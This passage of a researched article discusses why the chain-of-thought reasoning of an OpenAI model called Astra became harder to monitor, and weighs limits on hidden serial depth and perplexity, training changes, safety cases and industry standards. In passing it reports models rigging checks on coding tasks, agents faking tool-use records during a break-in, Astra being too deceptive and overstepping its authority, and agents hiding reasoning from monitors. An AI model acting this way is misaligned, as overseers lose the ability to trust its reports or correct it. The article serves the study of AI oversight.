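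Compartments may also not reveal the kind of misbehaviour that CoT monitoring has caught best. A model that rigs the checks on an impossible coding task needs little more than ordinary programming skills, so its routing might look normal.

Watts and Sokol suggest that the two kinds of monitoring could support each other. Developers could train a CoT monitor to recognise the words that tend to appear when a model is using its dangerous compartments. But developers may have to design the compartments into a model from the start, in which case the approach could help with a successor to Astra but not with Astra itself.

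## What each explanation implies for reversal

Most attempted fixes have changed a model's training, because that is what researchers can change in an existing model. If training is not the cause, a developer may have to give up efficiency or capability to restore the written reasoning.

### Removing loops, and the pressure to keep them

If loops made Astra harder to monitor, OpenAI could use fewer of them in its next model, or none. It would have to decide before training, since a looped model may not work properly with fewer loops than it was trained to use. Kahn reports that looping saves 50% to 90% of computing power. If that held for a frontier model, a model without loops would need two to ten times as much computing for the same results. Developers that could afford the extra computing could keep the same capability, but others would have to accept a weaker model.

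Competition makes looping harder for developers to give up. Suppose looping saves a developer $10 billion a year, but the resulting loss of monitorability costs it $6 billion in incidents and lost customers and costs everyone else $8 billion. The combined losses exceed the savings, but the developer still comes out $4 billion ahead, so it keeps the loops. It would drop them if its own losses rose above $10 billion, which could happen without regulation if customers stopped trusting models that nobody could oversee. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck quite soon, at least for responsible developers.

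Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried most about where looping might lead. When the first report of it appeared, Shlegeris warned that if OpenAI took the technique further, it could massively increase the recurrence and destroy CoT monitorability. Greenblatt, writing before he had seen the system card, accepted that the looping seemed limited and that Astra still relied on its CoT to some extent. But he feared that developers would naturally keep adding loops until a model reasoned almost entirely in its internal states, and he hoped OpenAI would not take looping further.

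Greenblatt's reasons come partly from investigating the Hugging Face break-in, where Redwood Research relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Those agents had also faked records of their tool use. He argues that agents capable of long hidden reasoning could have built an elaborate false account without revealing the plan in anything they wrote.

Reversal could also become more expensive over time. The researcher Alex Mallen suggests that groups of agents might start exchanging numerical states because these are more efficient than words, and that companies would then face a huge cost in returning to natural language. So even if the architecture explanation is right and the remedy is technically simple, competition could make the decline in monitorability irreversible in practice.

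### A limit on hidden serial depth

Developers could protect themselves from this pressure by agreeing on a maximum hidden serial depth. An auditor would calculate a planned model's depth from its design, and the developer would start training only if the model was within the limit. The limit would treat a model with 192 separate layers the same as one that runs 48 layers four times, because both have the same depth. Developers could easily get around a ban on loops alone by using more separate layers.

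Given Pachocki's bound on Astra's depth, Astra already complies with a limit of twice GPT-4's depth, so adopting that limit today would require no sacrifice from OpenAI and would not restore any lost monitorability. If loops caused the decline, developers would have to set the limit below Astra's depth to reverse it, and OpenAI would have to give something up to comply.

The auditor would need rules for hard cases such as DiffusionGemma, whose depth depends heavily on whether its intermediate states count as interpretable. Developers would have a strong incentive to argue for the smaller figure. The published calculations are also upper bounds, so a limit based on them might rule out a model that uses little of its depth.

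Supporters of such a limit want developers to adopt it before anyone has clear evidence of harm. They argue that once a company has spent heavily on training a model, its staff have strong reasons to interpret ambiguous test results in the model's favour. The evidence may also arrive late. Suppose ordinary and looped models start with the same no-CoT time horizon, which then doubles every 12 months for ordinary models and every 8 for looped ones. After six months, the looped models' horizon would be only 19% longer, a difference existing tests could easily miss. After two years it would be twice as long, and by then the developer might depend on the design. Others reply that companies are easier to persuade to drop a technique once there is concrete evidence against it. That is probably true of a cheap experiment, but much less so of a finished frontier model.

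### If better models simply need to write less

If greater capability is making AI reasoning harder to monitor, developers can't solve the problem by returning to an earlier design. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the worst case and thinks everyone, including OpenAI, should hope that the company is wrong about the cause. Developers could slow their progress, use weaker models that reason for longer, or find a replacement for chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring.

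The choice between capability and monitorability is less stark than it seems, because some gains in capability don't reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved mostly by learning to reason at length. Their perplexity hardly changed, and they were still quite easy to monitor when they reasoned this way. A developer could therefore spend more of its budget on long written reasoning and less on pretraining. Its models would be slower and cost more to run, but they could keep improving.

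Training could also recover some of the loss by strengthening models' habit of writing out their reasoning. A model that does this by habit may still reveal a mistake, or a shortcut it doesn't treat as wrong. It is less likely to reveal behavior it has an incentive to hide, because it could do the same thing without writing about it.

People at OpenAI disagree about how hard to work to keep the CoT monitorable. Joshua Achiam considers it too fragile a basis for long-term safety and doesn't want companies to organise their efforts around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that even if CoT monitoring will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it early, while it is useful and nothing can replace it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that monitors based on a model's internals would match or beat CoT monitors within a year. Greenblatt thinks this could come true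 simply because CoT monitors had become nearly worthless. In that case, overseers would be worse off than they are now, even with the new monitors.

### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

Since one company can't slow the industry, Pachocki wants developers to slow down together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, he proposed common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to CoT monitors. Later limits would work the same way.

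Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction. GPT-4, with a prediction loss of about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively. When OpenAI gave open mathematics problems to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it started producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be, and he also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse. He thinks AI could bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that progress in monitoring probably won't keep up.

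Small differences between these scores could represent large improvements. If the scores are natural logarithms, going from 0.76 to 0.69 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 47% to 50%. But no model can reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and Pachocki admits that nobody knows how much. The same change would remove 44% of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but 19% if it were 0.40. Negotiators would have to choose a limit without knowing how large an improvement they were allowing.

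OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that monitorability and alignment will be the limiting factors for progress in the immediate term.

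That argument depends on the capability explanation. A limit on perplexity directly restricts the cause if models can leave their reasoning unwritten because they predict better, but if the cause is added depth, a limit on depth is the direct restriction. The table shows which changes each limit could restrict.

| Change in the next model | Limit on log-perplexity | Limit on hidden serial depth |
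|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining with the same layers | Yes | No |
| More loops, with better prediction | Yes | Yes |
| More loops, with the same log-perplexity | No | Yes |
| RL that increases control over the CoT | No | No |

A developer might add loops to save money without improving log-perplexity, by training a smaller model that predicts text as well as the larger one it replaces. The smaller model might still be better at long chains of hidden reasoning, and only a limit on depth would restrict it.

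### Objections to the perplexity limit

Developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes a model's log-perplexity, its average loss per token, even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, raised this problem with comparing companies' scores.

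Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the loss by the length of the text:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models in the example would get 200 / (0.693 × 1,000), or about 0.29. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokens. This allows a test of the capability explanation. If prediction is what matters, reasoning models built on these two bases should have similar no-CoT capability, even though different companies trained them.

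The choice of test data is harder to fix. OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal codebase, so outsiders can't verify the figures, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. A model that has seen more code in training will do better on this test without necessarily being more intelligent. Under a limit, developers would also have a reason to score badly. They could keep code like the test data out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. An auditor would need secret, varied test data and would have to retest the model after any later training that resembled pretraining.

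Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also notes that perplexity may miss large gains from training after pretraining, a problem Pachocki acknowledges. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop a little below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built its reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to limit capability in general. It matters less if the aim is to preserve monitorability and the capability explanation is right, because most of those gains came through reasoning that the models wrote down. But if RL is teaching models to control what they write, the limit would not address a main cause of the decline in monitorability.

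Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. This counts against using perplexity to judge a model's reliability, but Pachocki wants to use perplexity as a warning that new abilities may be coming.

The proposal also leaves most of the agreement's terms open. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS adds that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date. "A successor to CoT monitors" is too vague for an agreement, because any company with a new set of probes could claim to have one. A usable milestone would define what the new monitor must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. It would also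 require the monitor to work on models that know about it and try to evade it.

Rivals would also have to accept the same limits, and Hindustan Times doubts whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would agree to them. Agreement would be harder to reach if the capability explanation is correct than if the architecture explanation is, because developers that limit depth can try to compensate with more computing power, while those that stop at a given perplexity give up capability itself.

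### Changing rewards and data

If training is to blame, a developer may be able to keep its most expensive work, the pretrained base model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive and too ready to exceed its authority, but it still hopes to use the same base model for further RL, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer whose model became harder to monitor could likewise go back to the base model, remove a length penalty or change the mix of tasks, and run RL again without paying for pretraining a second time.

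Even so, some of the training that makes reasoning harder to monitor has a commercial purpose. Developers penalise length because long reasoning is slow and expensive, so competition can keep length penalties in place, just as it can keep loops. Hiding the CoT from graders also doesn't remove the pressure from supervising a model's messages, which Pachocki says are increasingly mixed with its reasoning.

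The problem may also lie in pretraining data. Mowshowitz points out that the data may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring CoTs, from which a model could learn that someone reads its reasoning. A developer could filter out such text, but would have to repeat pretraining and so lose the cost advantage.

OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, published on 29 September 2026, cover the RL stage. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI asks developers to monitor agents live with high recall, meaning the monitoring misses very few misaligned actions. A serious alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before the agent does harm. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them. Automated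 graders should not see the CoT.

Only the rule about graders protects the CoT itself. The others help overseers make better use of the available evidence. As models write less, high recall becomes harder. A monitor can compensate by flagging weaker signs, but this raises more false alarms, and each may stop an expensive run. If the monitor wrongly flags one attempt in 10,000, a run of 10 million attempts will produce about 1,000 false alarms. A developer would then be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive, when it already had less evidence to work with.

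The guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI was describing a broader process in which it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Testing during RL should reveal a rise in controllability early enough to stop the run. But OpenAI still decides what counts as passing. Mowshowitz thinks the September plan would be a great improvement if carried out in full, though he isn't sure it would be enough.

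### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Mowshowitz suspects a mixture of causes. He accepts that capability accounts for a large part of Astra's decline, but he thinks the drop is too far off the earlier trend for capability to be the only cause. He also points to the change in design and to OpenAI's contrasting results on RL and controllability. Together, these observations make a single cause less likely, but none of them identifies what else contributed.

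Because there are several possible causes, it makes sense for developers to avoid the mistakes that would be hardest to undo. If a developer limits depth and later finds that loops are harmless, it has lost some efficiency but can add loops to its next model. Adding many loops could be harder to undo, because if they prove harmful, the developer may have lost the written reasoning it would need to investigate what its models are doing. This is a strong argument for limiting depth while depths are still low. But such a limit could give developers false confidence if better pretraining continued to make models harder to monitor.

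Developers could also agree on a required result instead of a required design. In one version, a company would test whether its model could carry out sabotage without the company's monitors detecting it. If it could, the company would stop scaling until it had improved the monitors or undone the change that weakened them. This approach would apply under all three explanations and leave companies free to choose their methods.

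But the tests, like probes, would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers already know to look for. A company might also do a little further training to improve the score instead of an expensive new run that fixed the problem. Publishing the results for every model used inside a company, and having an outsider confirm them, might create less pressure to manipulate the score than a pass mark would. Korbak and colleagues asked for less in 2025, recommending that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

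OpenAI has said it is committed to maintaining monitorability, and Pachocki calls strengthening CoT monitoring a core goal of its research. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki also says that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, but that broader interventions are required. He wants common safety bars, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Altman and Brockman's essay relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves. Diario TI notes that their essay gives governments no specific role and doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

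Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the rules to be law, because a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger the public. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei has proposed no values for them. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common standard, so the two plans could use the same measure and differ mainly in who enforces it. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nobody knows whether that is close to enough time to develop a successor to CoT monitoring.

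Mowshowitz also thinks government action would be best, but he doesn't expect it soon enough. In the meantime, he wants companies to make specific voluntary commitments. He would accept a legal ban on a technique, however much it improved models, if the alternative was a race to use it. In September he opposed an immediate pause, but said developers should pause if they lost effective monitoring while serious alignment problems continued.

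Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could calculate depths and measure perplexity on secret data without publishing any company's design. It would have no power over developers that did not join, and those developers would gain the most from looping or scaling while its members held back.
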